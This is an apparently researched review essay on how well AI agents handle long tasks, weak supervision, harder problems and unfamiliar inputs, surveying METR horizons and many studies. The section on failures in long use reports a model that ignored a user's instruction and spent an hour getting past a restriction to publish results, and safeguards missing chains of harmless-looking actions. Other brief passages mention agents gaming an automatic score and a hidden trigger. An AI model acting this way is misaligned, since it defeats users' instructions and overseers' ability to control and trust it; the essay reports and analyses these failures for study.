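
### The constant-risk model

Suppose an agent completes each step with probability p, independently of the others, and one failed step ruins the task. It completes t steps with probability p^t, so the longest task it completes with success rate s is:

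H_s = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Required success rate (%) | Steps at 99% per step | Steps at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69 | 693 |
| 80 | 22 | 223 |
| 90 | 10 | 105 |
| 99 | 1 | 10 |

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps therefore completes a 69-step task only about half the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same overall success rate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

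*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applied the same model to results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR runs agents on tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have completed or whose duration METR has estimated. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Ord measured task length in minutes of human work instead of steps, which makes the 50% horizon a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

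If an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, its 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32 given the noise, and suggested that agents fail at long tasks because long tasks contain more subtasks and agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

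### The gap for Claude Opus 4.5

The constant-risk model fit Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. On its older set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Under constant risk, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes.

Some of this may be noise. *The Autonomous Frontier* gives the 95% interval for the 50% horizon as 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At the low end, constant risk would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from the reported 27. But noise in one model's results can't explain why the ratio is low for other models too. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while constant risk predicts about three times.

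The risk might also fall as a task goes on, for example because an agent that has survived the first hour has understood the problem. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up constant risk for this view after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k)

S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and c sets the scale. Risk is constant if k is 1, falls over time if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15 between the horizons, and a ratio of 0.09 would require a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected a more human-like k for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled when its fitted k was similar to that of the other models.

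*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's first article, explains agents' failures at long tasks without assuming that risk accumulates. It treats a task's duration as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's. In the simplest version, an agent with 50% horizon h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On this view, agents fail at long tasks because those tasks are harder, and the agents' earlier mistakes need not play any part.

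Success rates at different task lengths can't show whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task, with a half-life of 8 hours for half the tasks and 30 minutes for the other, harder half (illustrative figures). The agent's overall 50% horizon is about 90 minutes and its 80% horizon about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The risk appears to fall with length because only the easier tasks still contribute successes at longer lengths, even though it doesn't fall within any individual task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves, however precisely measured, can't rule out a risk that rises within each task.

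Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If risk is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind. More generally, if m₂(t) is the rate at which both attempts succeed, Zhao shows that:

m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) · t)

Here k describes the risk within a task. In METR's data, repeated attempts at the same task have the same outcome more often than they would if the risk of failure were constant. Zhao cites a calculation that the 50% horizon for succeeding four times out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single attempt. Constant risk would make it four times shorter.

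Zhao did not find good evidence of a falling risk for any of the models. In the older data, the results for all five leading models counted against a constant or falling risk. The newer data gave a weaker result, which disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had timed. These findings all assume that separate attempts are independent and that long and short tasks have the same mix of difficulty, and the data can't confirm either assumption.

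Zhao also points out that agreement between attempts could have two explanations. Errors may build up within a task, or the difficulty for the agent may grow faster than the time a human needs. The second explanation is close to the difficulty-rating account. Telling them apart requires observing the same task at several lengths, which METR's tasks don't allow. A time horizon therefore combines the effect of a longer episode with the effect of a harder problem, and only the first is a shift that the agent causes.

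### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues separated length from difficulty with a task that is trivial at every step. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

All but the smallest of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on each turn would have a 50% chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

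Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations by editing the model's record of its own earlier answers. When the record is fully correct, any loss of accuracy at turn 100 must come from the length of the context, the text the model can see. When they insert errors, any further loss must come from the errors. Both lowered accuracy, but model size affected them differently. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still became less accurate as the record contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

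Pretraining is a plausible reason why models make more mistakes when their context already contains some. In human-written text, a page with many mistakes probably has more to come, so a model that predicts text well should continue the pattern. Larger models predict text better, which may be why size doesn't help. This tendency improves prediction on the training distribution but is harmful in an agent, so more pretraining of the same kind might not remove it.

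Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have the problem. Qwen3's reasoning versions were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have taught them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. But their reasoning from earlier turns is also left out of their input, which may have made each turn more independent. Deleting the earlier history also helped models without this training, while telling them to check their answers didn't fully fix the problem.

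Deleting history is not a general solution, because many tasks depend on earlier steps. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when its software kept only brief notes. An agent needs to keep what it has learned without repeating the mistakes in its history. The running-total task is too simple to show how well an agent can do both.

The team also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the largest models managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. These 2025 results are out of date, but they show how much changes in post-training and use can increase the number of steps a model completes when each step is easy.

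Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including online shopping and household tasks. Simulations such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a business over a long period, are closer to real work. But when the business fails, we can't tell from that alone whether the agent planned badly, carried out a good plan badly or lost track of its instructions. The running-total task tests only how well a model carries out a plan.

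### METR's horizons through 2026

The table combines estimates from METR's revised set of 228 tasks. METR later corrected its analysis, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are slightly high.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
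| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The estimates also depend on which tasks METR includes. When METR (2026) moved to the revised task set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 for the same models.

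Equal multiples of human time don't represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This also makes Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes hard to interpret, because a small difference in ability could change a horizon in that range by many minutes.

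In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued to improve exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

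Kwa and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in 2025, when agents struggled if they got no clear feedback or had to look for information. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that the gap persists in real work. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's results predict. Staff may give better models harder and vaguer work, which would hide some of the progress. Still, both reports suggest that METR's main trend applies best to tasks with a clear test of success.

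These time horizons are hard to reconcile with the idea that web text sets a fixed limit on what agents can do. People publish finished code and articles, but seldom a full record of the two days of commands, errors and corrections behind them. If agents could handle only the kinds of sequences found in web text, they should have failed at tasks far shorter than 16 hours.

Agents' improvement on long episodes may not be due to pretraining, because developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. Agents have improved most in coding and mathematics, where such checks are easiest. This training also directly addresses the problem in imitation learning, because the model practises in situations that its own actions have produced. It could have widened the range of situations covered by training, as adding drawings did for CLIP. To separate the effects of pretraining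 and reinforcement learning, researchers could limit the reinforcement learning to tasks of under an hour, test the agents on tasks that take a day, and repeat the comparison with models that had narrower pretraining.

### Failures that appeared only in long use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. When staff began using it, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not detected, and OpenAI paused access.

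The new model often kept trying when it reached a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case, a user told it to share its results only inside the company, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to publish them. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour getting past a restriction to publish the results. A test lasting a few minutes would have shown only its failed attempts.

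OpenAI also found that its safeguards, which approved or blocked individual actions, could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. The company added a monitor that reviews the whole episode and can pause it.

Some of the trouble may have been goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing its assigned goal or respecting the limits on it. OpenAI reports that its models got worse at remembering instructions as episodes grew longer, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. But persistence also caused problems, since an agent may still be pursuing its original goal when it breaks a rule. Better memory would fix only the drift. The ability to do the work had carried over to long episodes better than the intended limits on it, as with chatbots that refuse a harmful request but carry it out once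 they have tools.

This is a developer's account of its own model, and it includes no failure rate and no comparison of the same model in short and long episodes. It is good evidence that short tests can miss serious failures, but weaker evidence about what caused them. The model was also more capable than its predecessors, so it might have got past some restrictions in short episodes too.

OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, and reports that improving the model's performance on them made it behave more safely in use. It then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious circumvention. The rerun used only situations OpenAI already knew about, so it didn't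 test how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure, or one that takes longer to develop than any episode the company had observed.

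## Tasks beyond human ability

OpenAI's staff could recognise their model's failures by reading the record of its actions. Failures are harder to recognise when a model does work that no person can do or easily check. Web text covers a huge range of subjects, but people wrote most of it, so it has few examples of superhuman work. If broad pretraining only widens the range of conditions in the training data, a model pretrained on this text should do no better than the best human work.

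### Whether human text sets a limit

The argument that pretraining limits models to human ability starts from the training objective, which is to predict text. According to this argument, more data and computing power bring a model closer to the distribution of human text, which doesn't include superhuman work.

Suppose a model had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Given the words "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis", it would probably still continue with a flawed proof or a remark that nobody has found one, because that is what usually follows such words on the web. Dating the page to 2050 wouldn't help much, since most pages that claim to come from 2050 are fiction. Instruction tuning teaches the model to continue a question with an answer, but if people write the example answers, those answers are also limited to what people can do.

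Text may also not be enough to determine what is true. Several theories of a disease might fit everything written about it, and a model that only reads can't run the experiment that would rule some out.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, replies that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. If a web page lists the product of two prime numbers followed by the primes, its author only had to multiply, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a model has to predict experimental results that a scientist only had to report. Predicting human errors is also harder than making them. The training objective therefore keeps favouring better predictions after a model has reached human ability.

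Yudkowsky accepts that GPT models won't factor large products. Some commenters on his essay objected that the difficulty of perfect prediction is weak evidence of how close a particular network will get to it. People also face tasks with no upper limit, such as predicting what they will see next, but don't become arbitrarily good at them.

Both arguments can be right, because Yudkowsky's is about which abilities would improve prediction, while the argument for a limit is mostly about what a model writes. A model that could predict exactly how a beginner will blunder at chess would still blunder when continuing a beginner's game. Pretraining can lead to superhuman work only if the model develops the ability and something then makes it use that ability for more than imitation.

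### Outplaying the players in the data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a chess model can play better than the people it learned from. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a chosen limit. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, but the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

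The improvement depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely output. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each move as often as its predicted probability. If it has learned perfectly from k players, it plays like their average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. The average reward R is then also an average over the players, so it can't exceed that of the best one:

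R(f̄) = (1/k) · Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

The model almost always plays its most likely move at a temperature near 0, in effect taking a majority vote of the players it imitates. Suppose every player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, but nearly always at a temperature near 0.

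Lowering the temperature raised the 1000-rated model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of the gain came from a few positions, presumably ones where many players blunder.

The vote works only if the players' mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group rated up to 1500, and suggest that this is why the third model didn't improve. If most players made the same mistake, the model would repeat it nearly every time at a low temperature.

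These models surpassed each individual player, but the good moves were already common in the data. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't. The result shows that a model can outperform the best individual in its training data, which is a much weaker claim than that pretraining generally leads to superhuman ability.

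### Weak supervisors and strong models

A model with superhuman abilities would still need training to use them as people want, and its human supervisors would make mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied a version of this problem, using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do (its strong ceiling).

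Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the small model gets 60%, and the larger model gets 80% when trained on correct labels and 70% when trained on the small model's labels. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so weak supervision recovered half the gap.

The larger models nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

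| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a further method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest models | Rewarding confidence raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size helped, especially for wide gaps |
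| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, rarely above 20% | First training the model to predict the text of the conversations added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method adds a term to the training loss that strengthens the larger model's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor. This helps because pretraining may already have taught the larger model the right answer. Without the added term, when the gap between the models was wide, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the larger model learned to copy the supervisor's errors.

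The poor result on preferences matters most for safety, because developers train chatbots with reward models of this kind. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models.

They also list two ways their experiment may be too easy. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than the models in the experiment copied a smaller model's errors. The pretraining data also contained human work on many of the tasks, whereas no such examples would exist for a superhuman skill. They call this second difference pretraining leakage. It is the coverage explanation again, since the larger model may have recovered from bad labels because it had already read good answers.

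"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" partly tests whether a model must have seen the right answers in pretraining to outperform its supervisor. It used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise models pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels. The DINO models still became much more accurate than AlexNet. So a model doesn't need to have seen the right answers, although these models' pretraining data did include the kind of image in the test.

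### How much pretraining this needs

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at different stages of pretraining. It trained a final layer on each of 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters. The task was to judge which answers were more helpful or harmless. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform the model that supplied the labels. Later versions did, but further pretraining eventually stopped helping.

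This is good evidence that the ability to overcome bad labels comes from pretraining. Yao and colleagues also prove, in a simplified setting, that a model starting from random weights stays worse than its supervisor even when it trains on correct labels. A model that starts close enough to the right answer can beat its supervisor, until the supervisor's errors stop it from improving. But the proof treats pretraining as finding the main direction in which the data vary and assumes this direction fits the task, so it doesn't show what happens on tasks that human text prepares a model for poorly.

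*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also attributes the limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training the stronger model for too long.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

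The near-perfect figure comes from small models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. When the team tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by 0.5 points, which could be noise. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, which can be calculated only with correct labels. Nobody would have those labels on a superhuman task, so the agents would have no PGR to optimise.

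### From easy questions to hard ones

People could also supervise a model only on questions they can answer, and hope that it generalises to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on school and college science, arithmetic problems and trivia. They measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

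supervision gap recovered = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

If a model scores 50% on hard questions zero-shot, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy data recover 80% of the gap between the first two scores. Hase and colleagues usually found that easy data recovered between 70% and 100% of this gap in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They think the easy examples bring out knowledge that the model already has from pretraining.

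Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got much less encouraging results. They rated questions by how thousands of language models had done on them, using a formula from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

One study sorted each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, on a scale where a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if the question's difficulty equals the model's ability. It then trained models on one level at a time. The training carried over best to neighbouring levels and less well as the gap grew, and it sometimes left models worse than they had been zero-shot.

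Differences in how studies define difficulty may explain part of this disagreement. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures, such as school grade, mostly had little relation to what is hard for models. A college question can be easy for a model trained on many textbooks, so answering it correctly may not require much generalization. This can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with a measure based on a model's own errors. But their study used only broad groups of easy and hard questions, and it also found signs of a decline when the gap in difficulty was large.

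The ability to judge answers may carry over from easy problems to hard ones better than the ability to produce them. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), models trained to write solutions to mathematics problems did worse when moved from easy problems to hard ones or the reverse. Kordi and colleagues summarise the same study as finding that reward models trained on easy problems can generalise to harder ones. If so, people could train a reward model on problems they understand and use it to train another model on problems they don't. But all the hard questions in these studies had known answers, so they provide little evidence about problems that no person can solve.

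### Research mathematics

Models have since moved well past school and college questions in mathematics. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI declared that Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of problems, was saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model, only some of which have formally checked proofs.

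FrontierMath's problems have known answers, so a high score shows skill at the edge of human ability but not beyond it. The manuscripts could be stronger evidence because they claim new results, but mathematicians prove new theorems all the time, and web text contains many of their proofs. New theorems are clear evidence of superhuman ability only if experts had tried hard to prove them and failed, or if nobody could have proved so many so quickly. Unchecked manuscripts are weaker evidence in both cases, since long proofs can contain errors that are hard to find.

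Even if all the results are correct, they don't show what pretraining alone can do, because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning with a checker, a program that tests each answer or proof. The model's successful attempts are in effect new training data that no person wrote, and learning from them can help it solve harder problems. The argument about the limits of human text therefore doesn't apply.

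Pretraining still matters because the model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding on each attempt, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. If the chance per attempt is one in a billion, 1,000 attempts give only about a one in a million chance, and the model will almost certainly have nothing to learn from. By raising the chance of success per attempt, broad pretraining may make an infeasible search feasible without producing any superhuman work itself.

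A system can also surpass human ability with a checker and no human text. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with the rules determining who won. Researchers could measure what pretraining contributes to mathematical ability by testing a model on new problems before and after reinforcement learning, and allowing the earlier version a very large number of attempts. If the earlier version solved a problem even occasionally, pretraining and a checker would be enough to solve it. Researchers could then repeat the test with models pretrained on less mathematics.

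### Measuring success without a human reference

We can't calculate most measures of robustness, including effective robustness and PGR, without knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues had correct labels for every task they used, but acknowledge that they wouldn't have them for superhuman tasks.

Researchers can simulate the problem by having non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, then scoring the model against the experts' answers. This can show that a method of supervision fails, but a method that succeeds might still fail on questions that no human can answer. Checking a model's answers for consistency has a similar weakness. It can reveal errors, because two contradictory answers can't both be right, but it misses them when the model is consistently wrong.

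When no person can judge an answer, the evidence for it has to come from proofs, experiments or outcomes. A formal proof is the strongest of these, because a computer can check every step regardless of how the model found the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and few questions outside mathematics and software have a formal statement. Experiments can answer many more questions, such as whether a new drug works, but they are slow and test only the conditions someone thought to include.

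Any automatic score also gives a model something to exploit. Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, so they could label answers without using the weak supervisor or the stronger model's knowledge. The researchers caught this because they understood the task, and they would find a similar trick much harder to notice in work they couldn't follow.

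Outcomes are the only test for some work, such as a long-term economic plan, but they may take years to arrive and also depend on luck and on what other people do. Burns and colleagues give the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Its users could check that the program passed their tests, but they might discover a hidden flaw only after they had come to depend on the program.

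## Situations no training text describes

When people come to depend on a program they can't check, they put it in a situation its tests didn't cover. To judge how unfamiliar that situation is to a model, we need to know what "out of distribution" can mean when the training data include most public text.

Most sensible strings of 20 tokens never appear in the training text, so a situation must be new in more than its exact wording to count as one that no training text describes. If each token had only ten reasonable continuations, there would be 10^20 sensible strings of that length. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 strings of 20 tokens, or one for every ten million sensible ones.

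Almost every ordinary sentence of that length is therefore absent from the training data. Probably no document describes a square teapot made of ice on a hot radiator, but a model can easily predict that the teapot will melt. Literal novelty, like the convex hull for images, is a poor guide to how a model will perform because nearly every input counts as new.

### Four definitions

| An input is out of distribution if | What measuring this requires | What is possible with an undisclosed corpus |
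|---|---|---|
| It has a low probability under the corpus | An estimate of the probability, and a threshold | Use a public corpus or another model as a stand-in |
| It lies outside the corpus's support | Reliable estimates for extremely rare text | Use text written later or kept private, which rules out copies but not similar text |
| It belongs to a domain the corpus lacks | A rule for what belongs to the domain, and a search of the corpus | Train a new model without the domain |
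| It requires a rule or fact that the model can't derive from what it learned | An account of what follows from the training data | Use facts chosen at random, which nothing in the corpus could imply |

Probability is the easiest of these to measure, at least roughly. *A Language Model from 1913* uses bits per byte:

BPB = −ln p(text) / (ln 2 · number of bytes)

A 100-byte sentence with a probability of 2^−100 scores 1 bit per byte. A 200-byte text with the same score has a probability of 2^−200, though it is no more unusual, so dividing by length allows a fair comparison between texts of different lengths.

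Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, applied this measure to a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The score rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. It seems to be a better guide to whether an event came after the training data than to how long after.

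An input's probability is also a weak indicator of whether it will cause trouble. Random characters have a very low probability but hardly matter, while a request to transfer money to a criminal can be written in ordinary English. If researchers use the tested model's own probabilities, the measure becomes partly circular, like definitions based on difficulty, because the model will also assign low probability to text it can't interpret.

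The support of the pretraining distribution is harder to establish. Millions of people write on the web about anything they like, so it is difficult to name a sensible sentence that had practically no chance of appearing there. Wang and colleagues define "out of distribution" separately for each training stage and call a distribution fully observable only if a representative sample is available. Outsiders have no such sample of the pretraining data for many commercial models.

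Even developers who choose the corpus themselves can be wrong about what it contains. Modern documents can carry wrong dates and old ones can have modern introductions, and the filter Levine and colleagues used to keep such text out of talkie's corpus didn't catch all of it. An earlier version of the model could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War.

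A domain's absence from the training data is easier to confirm when the domain is large and distinctive. Levine and colleagues tested Python on their models trained on text from before 1931, which contains none. They gave the models a few example programs and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. One model, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

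Machine transcription fills the old text with errors, so the comparison with web-trained models is a little unfair. In a controlled test, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with equal computing power. Some of the gap with web-trained models therefore probably comes from transcription errors rather than from subjects the old text doesn't cover.

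The fourth definition concerns whether a model can work out the answer, however the question is worded. A model has no way to work out a stranger's password, even if the password is four common words and the question is in ordinary English. The teapot question is new, but its answer follows from common knowledge about ice. This definition comes closest to what people want to know when they ask whether a model can cope with something new.

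The hardest criterion to apply is whether the answer could be derived from the training data. If a model repeatedly gets the answer right, the training data either contained the answer or allowed the model to derive it. If the model gets it wrong, the answer may still have been derivable. Researchers can prove that an answer was underivable only in special cases, such as a number they drew at random. A more practical test is to remove a fact from the training data, leave indirect evidence of it, and check whether the model can infer the fact.

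### Inferring what no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five hidden cities, including Paris, that were identified only by code names such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 km from each hidden one and added noise to the distances, so the model couldn't rely on a close neighbour or a memorised figure. No fine-tuning document gave a hidden city's real name. When asked what a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time, without writing out any reasoning.

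They ran four other tasks of the same kind:

| Task | What each training example showed | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's formula | 43% probability on a correct formula, against a 3% baseline |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin was | Low accuracy, but a detectable difference between biases of 0.7 and 0.8 |
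| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden zeros and ones was odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |
| Mixture | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |

The coin result is a good demonstration that models combine evidence from many documents. Telling the two biases apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, but each document showed very few. In 22 of 24 cases, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which bias a model had trained on from the probabilities it gave.

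The ability was unreliable, though. Models did poorly on formulas that combined multiplication and addition, and they were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one learned function after another. Their estimates of distances from the hidden cities were also poor when the other city was less than 2,000 km away, a range missing from the training data. So a model could identify a hidden city as Paris and still fail to use other information about Paris. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, but both models are now old.

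Some readers of Treutlein and colleagues' online post about the study thought the results were less surprising than they looked, because GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris and could discuss Parisian food. They argued that fine-tuning only had to connect "City 50337" to that concept, and that everything else followed from pretraining. One of the researchers accepted that this could explain the results, but pointed out that models learned to predict the training examples more reliably than they learned to state the hidden fact.

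Later work supports much of the objection. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on similar tasks and found that fine-tuning often mainly added one fixed direction to the model's internal activity, which pushed it towards a general concept such as caution. When they trained only such a direction and left the rest of the model unchanged, it usually produced the same inferences.

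The experiments also show that the effect is fragile. On the city and function tasks, fine-tuning every layer taught the model almost nothing about the hidden facts, while fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer worked. In another task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, but none of the methods taught it to report that it had a trigger.

The same mechanism may help explain how the effects of narrow training spread. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Betley and colleagues, in which a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were from that century in other contexts too. A model trained on insecure code could say that the code it wrote was insecure. In both cases, the general description fitted all the training examples, though none of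 them stated it.

Models can therefore infer facts that no training document states, at least when they already have a concept for the answer. This is more than coverage in the narrow sense, but it still depends on pretraining to supply the concept.

### Reinventing what the model has forgotten

Coming up with an idea is harder than recognising which known idea fits the evidence. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest path through a network. Retraining a model without each algorithm would have cost too much, so they used unlearning, further training meant to suppress a piece of knowledge. They then gave the model a programming problem that it could solve fast enough only with that algorithm or a similar one.

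Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters each had 128 trials per algorithm. Without hints, all three models failed to recover 9 of the 20 algorithms in any trial. Gemma-4-12B recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88% of trials, but no model found Strassen's method for multiplying matrices.

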